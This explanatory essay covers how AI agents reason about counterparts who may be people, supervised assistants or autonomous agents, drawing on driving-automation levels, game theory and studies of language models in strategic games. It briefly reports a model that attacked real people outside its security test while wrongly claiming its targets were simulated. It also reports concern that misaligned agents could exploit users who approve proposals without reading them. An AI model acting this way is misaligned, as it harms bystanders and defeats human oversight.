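# How AI agents should act among humans, supervised assistants and fully autonomous agents

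## Three kinds of counterpart and why the difference matters

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. It might steer a car or buy a train ticket. Such agents increasingly share roads, workplaces and markets with people, supervised assistants and fully autonomous agents. A supervised assistant is an AI system that acts for a person but needs that person, or an operator, to confirm or correct some of its actions. A fully autonomous agent decides and acts within its task without asking anyone. Any of these is an agent's counterpart if each one's choices affect the other. An agent often doesn't know which kind of counterpart it faces. Robotics, human-computer interaction and game theory have each studied part of the question of how it should behave towards one.

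Three cars reach a junction without traffic lights at about the same moment, in a Californian city in December 2026. A person drives the first. Software steers and brakes the second, but the person behind the wheel must watch the road and stay ready to take over. The third is a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. All three are fairly ordinary by now. Mercedes-Benz is bringing a driver-assistance system that covers whole trips to selected Californian cities this month, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. The robotaxi company Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its public service covered 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

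The same mix of counterparts appears in markets. Someone lists a used bicycle online and gets three offers of $300, one from a person, one from an assistant that needs its user's approval before it pays, and one from an agent that has its own budget and can close the deal immediately. The messages may read alike, but the seller needs to know which is which to judge whether it is safe to take down the listing or turn away another buyer.

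### What a level of autonomy measures

The best-known scale comes from driving. SAE International, an engineers' association, defines six levels in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and the website NewlyPossible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes them by what the person has to do.

| Level | SAE name | The person's part while the feature is on |
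|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drives, with help on either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Drives, with help on both steering and speed |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does not drive, but must do so if prompted, to keep the trip safe |
| 4 | High driving automation | Never has to drive for safety, though the feature cannot reach every destination |
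| 5 | Full driving automation | Does not drive, and can reach any destination |

The level applies to the feature in use rather than to the whole car. The Mercedes at the junction is a Level 2 car while its assistance is on and an ordinary car once its owner switches the system off. The level also doesn't describe what people do. SAE International points out that a driver who stops watching the road while a Level 1 cruise control runs still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. If an outsider could find out an approaching car's level, it would help them understand how the driving is meant to be divided between the person and the system, but they still wouldn't know whether the person is watching the road.

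For other road users, the most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, explained the difference in an interview published by SAE International, *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). At Level 2 the person must be ready to take over at any time, with or without a warning. At Level 3 the car has to handle every urgent situation itself before passing control to the person, because nobody can sensibly take over in the middle of an emergency. A Level 3 car may be able to pull onto the shoulder by itself when something fails, but it cannot guarantee this (it might be on a bridge with no shoulder), whereas Level 4 requires the guarantee. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, the American motor insurers' research institute, reports that Waymo's taxis are at Level 4, Level 3 cars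 are very rare and Level 5 does not exist yet. Level 3 cars may become more common. Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026) reports that General Motors plans to put a system that lets drivers look away from the road into a 2028 model, and later into its best-selling trucks.

Software agents need a different scale from vehicles, since most of them have no driving controls to hand back. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", and grade it by the user's role. They illustrate five roles with a request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an *operator*, the user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report when asked. A *collaborator*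 edits the agent's plan, does some of the tasks and can take over any of the agent's work midway. A *consultant* gives direction and feedback and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, for example when it needs a password or confirmation of the report's format. An *observer* can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

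The bicycle buyers fit this scale easily. The user of the assistant that needs permission to pay is an approver, and the owner of the agent with its own budget is an observer. The taxi is harder to place because it sits near the top of SAE's scale, yet a person can still help it. In Wendling's example, a double-parked vehicle blocks the lane, and the taxi can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If a person at the fleet's operations centre steers the car by joystick, that is remote driving, and the car counts as Level 3. If the person only sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the car remains at Level 4. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the person giving remote assistance looks more like an approver than an observer. "Fully autonomous" therefore describes the taxi well for nearly all of its driving, except for the occasional minute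 when it asks for help. Many taxis can need help at once, as happened across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025.

### Autonomy, capability and authority

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy need not increase with its skill, because developers choose how much autonomy to give it. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. Even a mediocre agent can run unattended if its job is simple and well defined.

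Authority, a separate property, is what the principal (the person or organisation the agent acts for) has empowered the agent to do, including which accounts it may use, how much it may spend and what it may sign. Feng and colleagues make a related distinction between autonomy and agency, which they define as an agent's capacity to carry out intentional actions. One of their examples is an agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching but can use only a calculator, so it has a lot of autonomy and hardly any agency. An agent can also have the capacity to do something without permission to do it, as when a shopping agent is technically able to spend $5,000 from a stored card but its owner allowed it $300.

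A counterpart learns different things from an agent's capability, authority and autonomy. A bicycle seller who gets a fluent, well-informed message learns something about the sender's capability, but might wrongly conclude that the sender can close the deal. An assistant with the authority to negotiate over a house but not the autonomy to sign is a serious buyer, though it will be slow. An agent with full autonomy but only $50 to spend will be quick, but it can't afford this bicycle.

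An agent can be more autonomous in practice than its design suggests. Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged users will approve whatever an agent proposes, and that a misaligned agent, one whose aims differ from its user's, could exploit this to get risky actions approved. They also note that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval poses much the same risk as one that needs no approval. They propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body vouches for an agent's maximum level of autonomy, but these would not show how closely a user reviews what the agent proposes.

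### What autonomy changes for the other side

The person driving the ordinary car cares mainly about how soon the other two cars react, whether they will do what they signal, and how they tend to go wrong. How those cars divide the work inside matters little in itself.

| | Person | Supervised assistant | Fully autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Around a second for an alert driver; hours or days for a buyer | Fast while the software acts, then as slow as its supervisor | A fraction of a second, unless it has to ask for help |
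| Ability to commit | Can promise, and can change their mind | Weak, because the supervisor can overrule it; firm only in refusing what the supervisor has forbidden | Strong, if its rules are fixed and others know them |
| Likely errors | Lapses of attention, drowsiness, impairment | A supervisor who has stopped watching, or who approves without reading | Situations its developers did not foresee; small mistakes that compound |
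| When unsure | Slows down, looks, gestures, asks | Hands over to the person, or pauses for approval | Stops, tries another way, or calls remote staff |
| Who answers for harm | The driver or buyer | At Level 2 the driver; at Level 3 increasingly the maker; in a market, the user who approved, at least in principle | Mainly the company that built or runs it, though the chain can be hard to trace |

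A supervised car, with both a machine and a person in charge, is in some respects harder to predict than either a human-driven or a fully autonomous one, because it has two reaction times and an outsider cannot know which will apply. At Level 2 the system "disengages immediately upon driver request", according to the summary of the SAE roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. So when the Mercedes slows at the junction as if to let the others through, that is evidence about what the software is doing, but the person may still press the accelerator.

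A fully autonomous agent also makes different errors from a human or a supervised assistant. Human drivers can be drowsy, impaired or inattentive. According to IIHS, people supervising a machine lose focus because the task is monotonous, and many trust the system too much. Driverless cars avoid these problems, but The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo's vehicles keep running into unexpected situations for which they have no script. In software, Feng and colleagues expect simple errors to compound over many steps when no user intervenes, although they acknowledge that a user who cannot follow very complex material might introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone.

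Regulators have started to write these differences into rules. China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026) reports that the system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, and that a Level 3 system must also monitor whether the person is able to take over. A Chinese motoring column, *L3强制国标来了，每次“脱手”将由厂商买单？* (AutoLab, 2026), argues that responsibility will shift to the maker when the system is driving. Police now ask whether the driver was drunk, speeding or distracted, but after a Level 3 crash they would ask whether the car requested a takeover in good time and kept complete records. The column is commentary, not law, and it probably overstates the change when it says investigators will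 look only at the maker. Still, the direction seems right, because it is hard to blame a person who was told they need not watch.

### Best responses and equilibria

Game theory offers a compact way to reason about such meetings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game by its players, the actions open to each, and a utility function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. Suppose that the human driver and the Mercedes meet head-on in a narrow lane with no markings. Each can pull to its own left or its own right. The driver's payoff comes first in each cell:

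| | Mercedes pulls left | Mercedes pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver pulls left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver pulls right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that serves a player best, given what it expects the others to do. If the driver thinks the Mercedes will pull right with probability *p*, pulling right is worth *p* to her and pulling left is worth 1 − *p*, so right is her best response whenever *p* is above one half. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. This game has two obvious ones, both left and both right, and the payoffs don't determine which will happen. People choose between them by convention, which a machine has to take into account.

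At the junction the two sides no longer want the same thing. If the driver and the taxi each prefer to go first, and a collision is far worse than waiting, they are playing Chicken:

| | Taxi yields | Taxi goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Driver goes** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Here too there are two equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice: one party goes and the other yields. But now each side prefers a different one. Let *p* be the driver's estimate of the chance that the taxi goes. Yielding is worth −*p* to her. Going is worth (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*. Going is therefore the better choice only if *p* is below 1/10. (There is a third equilibrium, in which both sides randomise and go with probability exactly 1/10. They then collide once in a hundred meetings, which is not much of a solution for a road.)

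The order of moves can settle matters. In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds to that commitment. If the taxi is visibly committed to going, the driver's best response is to yield, and the taxi gets its preferred outcome. Commitment is not just a way to grab the right of way, however. Suppose that a shop sells reconditioned bicycles to a hire firm's buying agent, and can either inspect each bicycle or skip the inspection. The shop's payoff comes first:

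| | Agent orders a few | Agent orders many |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop skips inspection** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Shop inspects** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |

If they choose at the same time, the shop does better to skip the inspection whatever the agent orders. The agent can work this out, so it orders a few, and they get 2 and 1. If the shop can commit in advance to inspecting, the agent orders many, and they get 3 and 2. Both gain, but only if the agent believes the promise, which is why the row on commitment in the table above matters so much. An assistant whose user may reverse its decision tomorrow will struggle to make such a commitment. But if it can truthfully say "my user has forbidden me to pay more than $300" and the seller believes it, it has a stronger bargaining position than most people can manage for themselves.

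The Prisoner's Dilemma behaves differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) shows that a simple exchange has its structure. Let two traders each hold an item that is worth 1 to its holder and 2 to the other, and let each decide separately whether to send it:

| | B sends | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A is better off keeping its item (3 beats 2, and 1 beats 0), and the same goes for B. So both keep their items and end up worse off than if they had traded. Unlike the driver's best action in Chicken, which depended on her forecast of the taxi, A's best action in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is the same whatever it expects B to do. A therefore gains nothing from knowing whether B is a person, an assistant or an autonomous agent, as long as the payoffs are those in the table. B's kind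 starts to matter once the two meet repeatedly and can reward or punish each other's earlier moves.

### Hidden types

So far, every player has known what kind of player it faces. In the 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi showed how to drop that assumption. Each player has a *type*, meaning the hidden facts about it, and the other players assign probabilities to the types it might have. These probabilities are called beliefs, whether they are in a driver's head or a taxi's software. At the junction, a player's type includes whether it is human, supervised or autonomous.

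As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in the Chicken game above a human-driven car goes with probability 0.3, a supervised car with probability 0.2, and a driverless taxi, which is very cautious, with probability 0.02. The driver sees headlights and puts the chances at 50% human, 25% supervised and 25% driverless. Her estimate of the probability that the other car will go is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.02, or about 0.21, which is above 1/10, so she yields. She then notices that nobody is in the other car's driver's seat and revises the chances to 5%, 5% and 90%. The estimate falls to about 0.04, so her best response is now to go, although the road and the payoffs are the same.

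The taxi's software also has to account for whether the driver has recognised it as driverless. If she has, she will probably go, and the taxi should yield. If she took it for an ordinary car, she will probably wait, and the taxi could go. The taxi's best action therefore depends on what she believes it is and, in principle, on what she believes about its estimate of her beliefs, and so on.

This formalism seems to suit people and machines imperfectly, for two reasons. First, Harsanyi argued that all uncertainty about the structure of a game reduces to uncertainty about payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Differences in autonomy are largely differences in timing and in who decides. These can be expressed as payoffs, for example by treating an assistant that cannot answer within the hour as a player with a very low payoff for answering fast, but this is a clumsy way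 to describe a supervisor who is temporarily unavailable. Second, and more seriously, games of this kind conventionally assume that every player chooses optimally given its beliefs, which is a strong assumption about, say, a tired driver. The more recent field of epistemic game theory lets players believe that others may choose irrationally.

There is evidence that agents need to allow for people who depart from equilibrium play. In 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times in a row, and even these sophisticated players did not settle into the equilibrium of constant defection. John Nash replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round, and that people cannot be expected to reason backwards through a hundred moves. His reply matters little to an agent that has to predict what people will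 do. *Multi-Agent Systems* (Gal and Grosz, 2022) describes negotiation experiments in which agents that modelled traits such as altruism and selfishness did better with people than agents that played the textbook equilibrium.

### Why this is not teamwork

Much research on people and machines concerns teams, such as a surgeon and a robot or a programmer and a coding assistant. In the models of collaboration that Gal and Grosz review, a team is defined by an overarching goal that all its members share. An autonomous car has to coordinate with the drivers and pedestrians around it, but they share no such goal and, as Gal and Grosz write, "do not make a team". Gal and Grosz think that parts of the teamwork models still apply, along with older work on how social norms keep agents without a common goal from interfering with each other.

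In the payoff table for the narrow lane, the two sides' numbers were identical in every cell, so each could take the other's signals at face value because neither had anything to gain from misleading the other. Ideally, a team is in the same position. The payoffs differ at the junction, where someone has to wait, and in the bicycle market, where the seller loses every dollar the buyer saves. Gal and Grosz describe an agent that bargains for a price-sensitive consumer by offering to pay in advance in return for a lower price. Both sides may gain from that deal, but the agent still has reason not to reveal the most its user would pay.

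A supervised system and its supervisor are a team, but other road users deal with them as a single counterpart. The Mercedes and the person in its driver's seat are a team in Gal and Grosz's sense because they share a destination, and designing the handover between them is a teamwork problem. To the taxi across the junction, they are one counterpart with its own destination, and the taxi can observe only the car's behaviour.

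## Predicting a counterpart whose kind is unknown

The taxi at the junction has to predict what another car will do next from what it can see of that car. A seller's software has to make the same kind of prediction from a string of messages. Each can start with beliefs about which of Harsanyi's types it is facing, update them after each observation, predict what each type would probably do, and choose the action with the best average result.

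### From an observation to a response

Take the bicycle market again, with invented numbers. A seller's agent has been exchanging quick messages with a buyer and has just named its price, $300. The buyer goes silent for ten minutes. From past sales, the agent had put the chances at 0.7 that the buyer is a person, 0.2 that it is a supervised assistant and 0.1 that it is a fully autonomous agent. These starting probabilities are its priors. It also has a rough idea of how often each kind falls silent at this point. A person who has been replying quickly rarely does (0.1), an assistant that needs its user's approval usually does (0.6), and an autonomous agent does so now and then (0.2), perhaps while it compares other listings. These are the likelihoods. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the sum of the products:

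P(type | pause) = P(pause | type) × P(type) / P(pause)

| Buyer | Prior | Likelihood of a long pause | Product | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 33% |
| Supervised assistant | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 57% |
| Fully autonomous agent | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10% |

The products add up to 0.21, the overall chance of a long pause. A supervised assistant is now the most probable kind of buyer, although only one buyer in five is one, because a pause is six times as probable from an assistant as from a person. A polite, fluent message that all three kinds send equally often would leave the beliefs unchanged.

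The agent now has to predict and respond. It can hold at $300 or take $20 off. If the sale falls through, a dealer will pay $220, so the agent gains $80 from a sale at $300 and $60 from a sale at $280. A silent person is probably losing interest, and the agent thinks a sale has a 0.3 chance if it holds and 0.7 if it offers the discount. A silent assistant is probably waiting for its user and has a 0.8 chance of buying either way. For an autonomous agent the chances are 0.4 and 0.7. Multiplying gains by chances gives the value of each action:

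| | Person | Supervised assistant | Fully autonomous agent | Average using priors | Average using updated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold at $300 | $24 | $64 | $32 | $32.80 | $47.60 |
| Offer $280 | $42 | $48 | $42 | $43.20 | $45.40 |

If the agent ignored the link between silence and supervision, it would cut its price. Accounting for that link raises its forecast of a sale at $300 from 41% to 60%, so it keeps its price there.

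The margin is thin. If people went silent 20% of the time instead of 10%, the updated beliefs would be 50%, 43% and 7%, and the discount would be better again. Likelihoods are probably the weakest input, since the seller can estimate them only from sales in which it eventually learned what the buyer was, and a software update can make them obsolete. The seller can also easily count the same evidence twice. Applying the rule to a second long pause would raise the probability of an assistant to 87%, but if the buyer is a person who has gone to dinner, both pauses have the same cause. Buyers can also adapt. If developers notice that silence never earns a discount, they could make their assistant send small talk while it waits for its user.

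### Three models of choice

The bicycle example used an assumed chance of acceptance for each kind of buyer. A real agent needs a model to estimate these chances, and it may need a different model for each kind of counterpart.

The simplest is noisy-rational choice, which economists call quantal response. It assumes that a counterpart usually picks the better action, and picks a worse one less often the more it would lose by it. If action *a* is worth *U*(*a*) to the counterpart, then

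P(*a*) = exp(λ*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*U*(*b*)),

where the sum runs over every action *b* open to it. When λ is zero the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. In the game of Chicken at the junction, a driver who thinks the taxi has a 2% chance of going values going at 0.78 and yielding at −0.02. With λ = 1 she goes 69% of the time, and with λ = 5 she goes 98% of the time.

This seems to describe an attentive person fairly well, who hesitates over close calls and rarely gets the obvious ones wrong, but not someone reading a phone at the wheel, whose mistakes do not become rarer as the consequences get worse. The formula's predictions also depend on how the modeller lists the options. If the modeller splits "go" into three nearly identical paths across the junction, the driver with λ = 1 goes 87% of the time, though nothing about the road has changed. Fully autonomous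 counterparts are difficult to model this way because their errors are not independent. Software that mistakes a plastic bag for a dog will probably do so again, as will every other car in the fleet. Modelling a supervised car requires one λ for the software, another for the person, and an estimate of which of them is choosing.

Limited-depth reasoning, or level-k, explains departures from equilibrium by how many steps ahead a player thinks. A level-0 player does not think strategically. A level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. The usual test is a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 guesses average 50, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which gives 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 for levels 1 to 3. The Nash equilibrium is zero, but a player reaches it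 only by repeating the reasoning without end, which people don't do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that first guesses in the economist Rosemarie Nagel's original experiment clustered near 37.

Level-k works best for people who meet an unfamiliar situation for the first time. Someone has to specify what level 0 does, which is easy in a guessing game but much harder for a car, which might keep its speed or follow the car in front. The basic form also leaves out learning, so it may describe some language models better than it describes people. Teo tested the Qwen 2.5 family, open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, under 360 combinations of settings and concluded that each model plays at a fixed level that depends mainly on its size. In a ten-round game in which players could pay into a shared pot, people's contributions fell over the rounds,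 while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made the choices more varied but did not reproduce the strategic reasoning behind the variation in people's choices. These are small models from 2024, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

Noisy-rational and level-k models normally take for granted that both sides see the same game. Hypergames do not. In a level-0 hypergame everyone sees the true game. (These levels have nothing to do with level-k.) At level 1 each player acts on its own version of the game, without realising that the others have different versions. At level 2 at least one player realises it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles*, use this for a single human driver among several automated cars that share their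 plans by radio. Every vehicle tries to keep the following cost low:

*J* = ½ Σ (‖deviation from the planned path‖² + ‖acceleration and steering‖²)

The weights on the terms determine a car's driving style. A car with a heavy weight on acceleration and steering drives smoothly, even if it drifts from its planned path. The driver cannot know each car's exact weights, so she sorts the cars into styles such as "aggressive" or "conservative" and assumes the average weights for each style. She also ignores any improvement too small to notice. The automated cars work out what she expects of them, predict how she will act on those expectations, and plan accordingly. Unlike many leader-follower models of traffic, this model does not treat her as merely reacting to the machines.

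Chen and colleagues prove that if the automated cars know the driver's own weights, none of them could do better by changing its plan, and the driver could gain at most *L*ε by changing hers, where ε is the largest gap between a car's true weights and the ones she assumes, and *L* is a constant. So she loses little if her stereotypes are roughly right. The approach fits a person facing machines whose workings she cannot see, and it might suit a supervisor who misunderstands what the software will do. But it assumes that the cars already know that she is human and where she is heading, and that everyone agrees on what a typical "aggressive" car is like. The tests were simulated motorway lane changes. A hypergame also quickly becomes unwieldy, because the designer has to write down each party's version of the game and each party's idea of the others' versions.

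### Guessing against people and against machines

Language models increasingly make these predictions themselves, and their choices in the guessing game show what they expect from different opponents. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the game. Three prompts described the opponents as humans, as other AI models, and as AI models "like you", and each model answered each prompt 50 times. Twenty-one models guessed differently against humans than against AIs. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs, including AIs "like you". The other seven were mostly older or smaller models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's median guess was 50 against every opponent, and GPT-4.1 nano's was 0.

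Kim interprets this as the emergence of self-awareness, defined as the capacity to adapt one's strategy to the type of opponent. That definition is too weak. A chess player who opens differently against a grandmaster and a child can tell them apart, but this reveals almost nothing about how well she knows herself. By Kim's own breakdown, the gap between guesses against humans and guesses against AIs measures a belief about AIs in general, and only the further gap between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" concerns the self. The median was 20 points for the first gap and zero for the second, which averaged only 1.15 points. Under Kim's criteria, a model can count as self-aware even if its second gap is not statistically significant. Kim argues that the extra response to "like you" points to self-modelling, but concedes that the phrase itself may be causing the pattern.

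The game itself is an awkward test of self-knowledge. If all the opponents were exact copies that guessed the same number, everyone would tie whatever the number was, so a player who knew this would have no reason to go lower. (Copies that sample their answers at random will scatter a little, and then a lower guess does help.)

Whether AIs actually play the equilibrium matters more to an agent that has to act. Kim's models had no live opponents, only different descriptions of them, but the results allow a rough check. Over all 28 models, the mean guess against AIs was about 8.6. If they had played one another, the winning number would have been about 5.8, and Claude Opus 4.1, with a median guess of 8, would have come closer than the models that answered 0. Twelve models guessed well above 0 against humans but had a median of 0 against both kinds of AI. Their mean guess against AIs was about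 1.6, so the winning number among them would have been about 1. Zero is therefore a good guess among strong reasoning models but a poor one in a mixed group. An agent that knows only that its counterpart is an AI still knows very little about how deeply that AI reasons, because the individual models' mean guesses against AIs ranged from 0 to 47, a much wider spread than the 20-point gap between the typical model's guesses against humans and against AIs.

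The models' guesses look more sensible against people. If people average 37, the winning number is about 25, so 20 is only a little low. It might not be low if people know they are playing language models, because they then guess lower, according to an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes.

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, offers a more mundane explanation for equilibrium play: models recall textbook solutions to famous games instead of reasoning from the rules. If so, the word "AI" in Kim's prompt may have led models to recall the textbook treatment of perfectly rational players. It is less clear that a guess of 20 against humans comes from recall, though textbooks also report how people play this game. One transcript in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) fits Teo's account. In that version, two players score points according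 to how close each comes to two-thirds of their average guess, and a model chose 0 because rational play leads to that unique equilibrium. Against an opponent who guesses 40, however, 0 earns 86.7 points and 20 earns the full 100. A fair test of Teo's explanation would use games that no textbook covers.

Nobody seems to have repeated Kim's three prompts on the models of 2026. The nearest studies ask slightly different questions, which are in some ways better. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) either describes the opponent's level of reasoning to the model or lets the model look up the opponent's past choices, so it tests using a stated type separately from inferring one. *BehaviorBench* (2026) sets models against records of real human guesses, so a model that mispredicts people loses. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality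 but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, and Teo reports that cooperation rates varied 48-fold between them, which is one more reason not to treat "AI" as a single type.

### Playing against a supposed copy

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested whether a model cooperates more readily when told it is playing itself. In each of 20 rounds of a public-goods game, two models received 10 points apiece and chose how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally. Each point contributed returned only 0.8 to the giver, so a model did best in any single round by keeping everything. But if both gave everything, each would earn 16 points, compared with 10 if both kept everything. Some models were told only that they were playing "another AI agent", while others were told their opponent had their own name. In the first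 two studies that name was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3.

In the first study, telling a model that it was playing against itself changed its contributions by as much as 4 points out of 10, in a direction that depended on its instructions. When both models were told to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less on average if it believed it faced itself. When both were told to maximise their own payoff, it contributed 3.0 points more. Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasoning and no longer reminded the models in every round whom they were facing. The differences shrank to 0.5 points less and 0.1 points more, and the second was no longer statistically significant. The reminders may have contributed to the larger differences, since in one game Claude Sonnet 4 had counted seven of them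 and interpreted them as a growing emphasis on competition.

A third study put four real copies of each model into the same game. A publicly minded Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more when told about the copies, whereas in the first study it had given slightly less. Only seven of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant. The results are fairly good evidence that a label can change how a model behaves, but they do little to help an agent predict the direction of the change. To predict a language model's next move, an agent may need to know what the model has been told about the agent, and in what words.

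### Learning from an opponent's moves

Labels should matter less when an agent can watch its counterpart for a while. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the only way to win consistently is to find a pattern in the other player's moves. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used records of 411 people playing 300-round games against 15 bots, and had four language models play the same bots. Some bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move. Others looked for patterns in the opponent's play and countered them.

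Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 beat the fixed-rule bots more often than people did. They gained most of this lead early by finding the pattern sooner, and people who kept playing reached similar win rates. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, got worse as the game went on. Unlike the Qwen models in Teo's experiments, the three stronger models clearly revised their expectations during play.

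To describe the difference, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves programs, to search for short programs that predict each player's next move. The program for people tracks how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. The programs for the two Gemini models use a 3 × 3 table to track how often each move follows each other move, and the one for GPT-5.1 uses a 3 × 3 × 3 table. All of them are level-1 players, because they predict the opponent's moves but don't account for the opponent predicting theirs. The programs fit the recorded choices, but this does not prove that a person or a network works in a similar way internally.

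The program for people predicted the language models' moves worse than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs were likewise worse at predicting people's moves. But the programs for the three stronger models each predicted the other two models' moves well. This is probably the best evidence so far that an agent should care what kind of counterpart it has, because a forecast tuned to people will be less accurate when the counterpart is a language model. It should also worry anyone who tests automated cars only against simulated human drivers. However, everyone in the comparison was playing bots, so it doesn't show how the models would do against a person who is trying to predict their moves.

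### The cost of a wrong guess

The two possible mistakes are rarely equally bad. Suppose again that a human-driven car goes at the junction 30% of the time and a driverless taxi 2% of the time. If a driver mistakes a human-driven car for a taxi and goes, her expected payoff is −2.3 instead of the −0.3 she would get by yielding, a loss of 2. If she mistakes a taxi for a human-driven car and yields, her expected loss is only 0.8. If the other car must be one of these two kinds, she should go only if she is more than about 71% sure that it is driverless.

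In the bicycle market, a seller who mistakes a supervised assistant for an autonomous agent may take down the listing before the assistant's user rejects the purchase. A seller who makes the opposite mistake waits for an unnecessary approval while the buyer moves on to another listing. The first mistake is probably worse for someone with a single bicycle to sell, while neither matters much to a shop with forty.

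Taking a person for a machine, or for part of a simulation, can do harm that doesn't appear in any payoff table for the agent. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute [AISI], 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the security test it was taking. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated reruns, the model often argued on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated, and often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

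When the evidence doesn't distinguish the types in time, or the agent has no priors worth trusting, it can look for an action that does tolerably well against every type. The bicycle seller, for example, could have a third option of keeping the price at $300 and promising to reserve the bicycle until six o'clock. Suppose this is worth $36 against a person or an autonomous agent, and $60 against a supervised assistant, whose user might miss the deadline.

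| | Person | Supervised assistant | Fully autonomous agent | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold at $300 | $24 | $64 | $32 | $24 | $18 |
| Offer $280 | $42 | $48 | $42 | $42 | $16 |
| Reserve until six | $36 | $60 | $36 | $36 | $6 |

Under the maximin rule, the seller chooses the action whose worst result is least bad, which is the discount. Under minimax regret, the seller chooses the action whose largest possible loss from not having known the buyer's kind is smallest. That loss is never more than $6 for reserving the bicycle, so the seller reserves it. Reserving also has the best average result under the updated beliefs (about $49.70), although the discount would have the best average under the original priors.

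Maximin needs no probabilities and is attractive when one outcome is intolerable, as at the junction. For a $20 discount it seems too cautious, because the choice depends on the least favourable kind of buyer even if that kind is very rare. Minimax regret needs no probabilities either, but adding an option can change how it ranks the others. If the seller has only rough probabilities, it can recompute the average payoff for a range of probabilities and see whether the best choice changes. With the chance of an autonomous buyer fixed at 10%, for example, holding beats the discount only when the chance of a supervised assistant is above about 51%. The seller's estimate of 57% came from a single pause, so a small error in it could change the choice.

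The reservation also buys information, since an acceptance within seconds would count strongly against a supervised assistant.

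## How people behave towards machines

A driver who notices that a taxi has nobody in it may go first because she expects it to yield. In the junction example that was her only reason, since her payoffs were the same whatever the other car was. But she may also feel less bad about cutting off a machine than a person. Her payoffs then change as well as her beliefs, and a taxi that models only her beliefs will underestimate how often she goes first.

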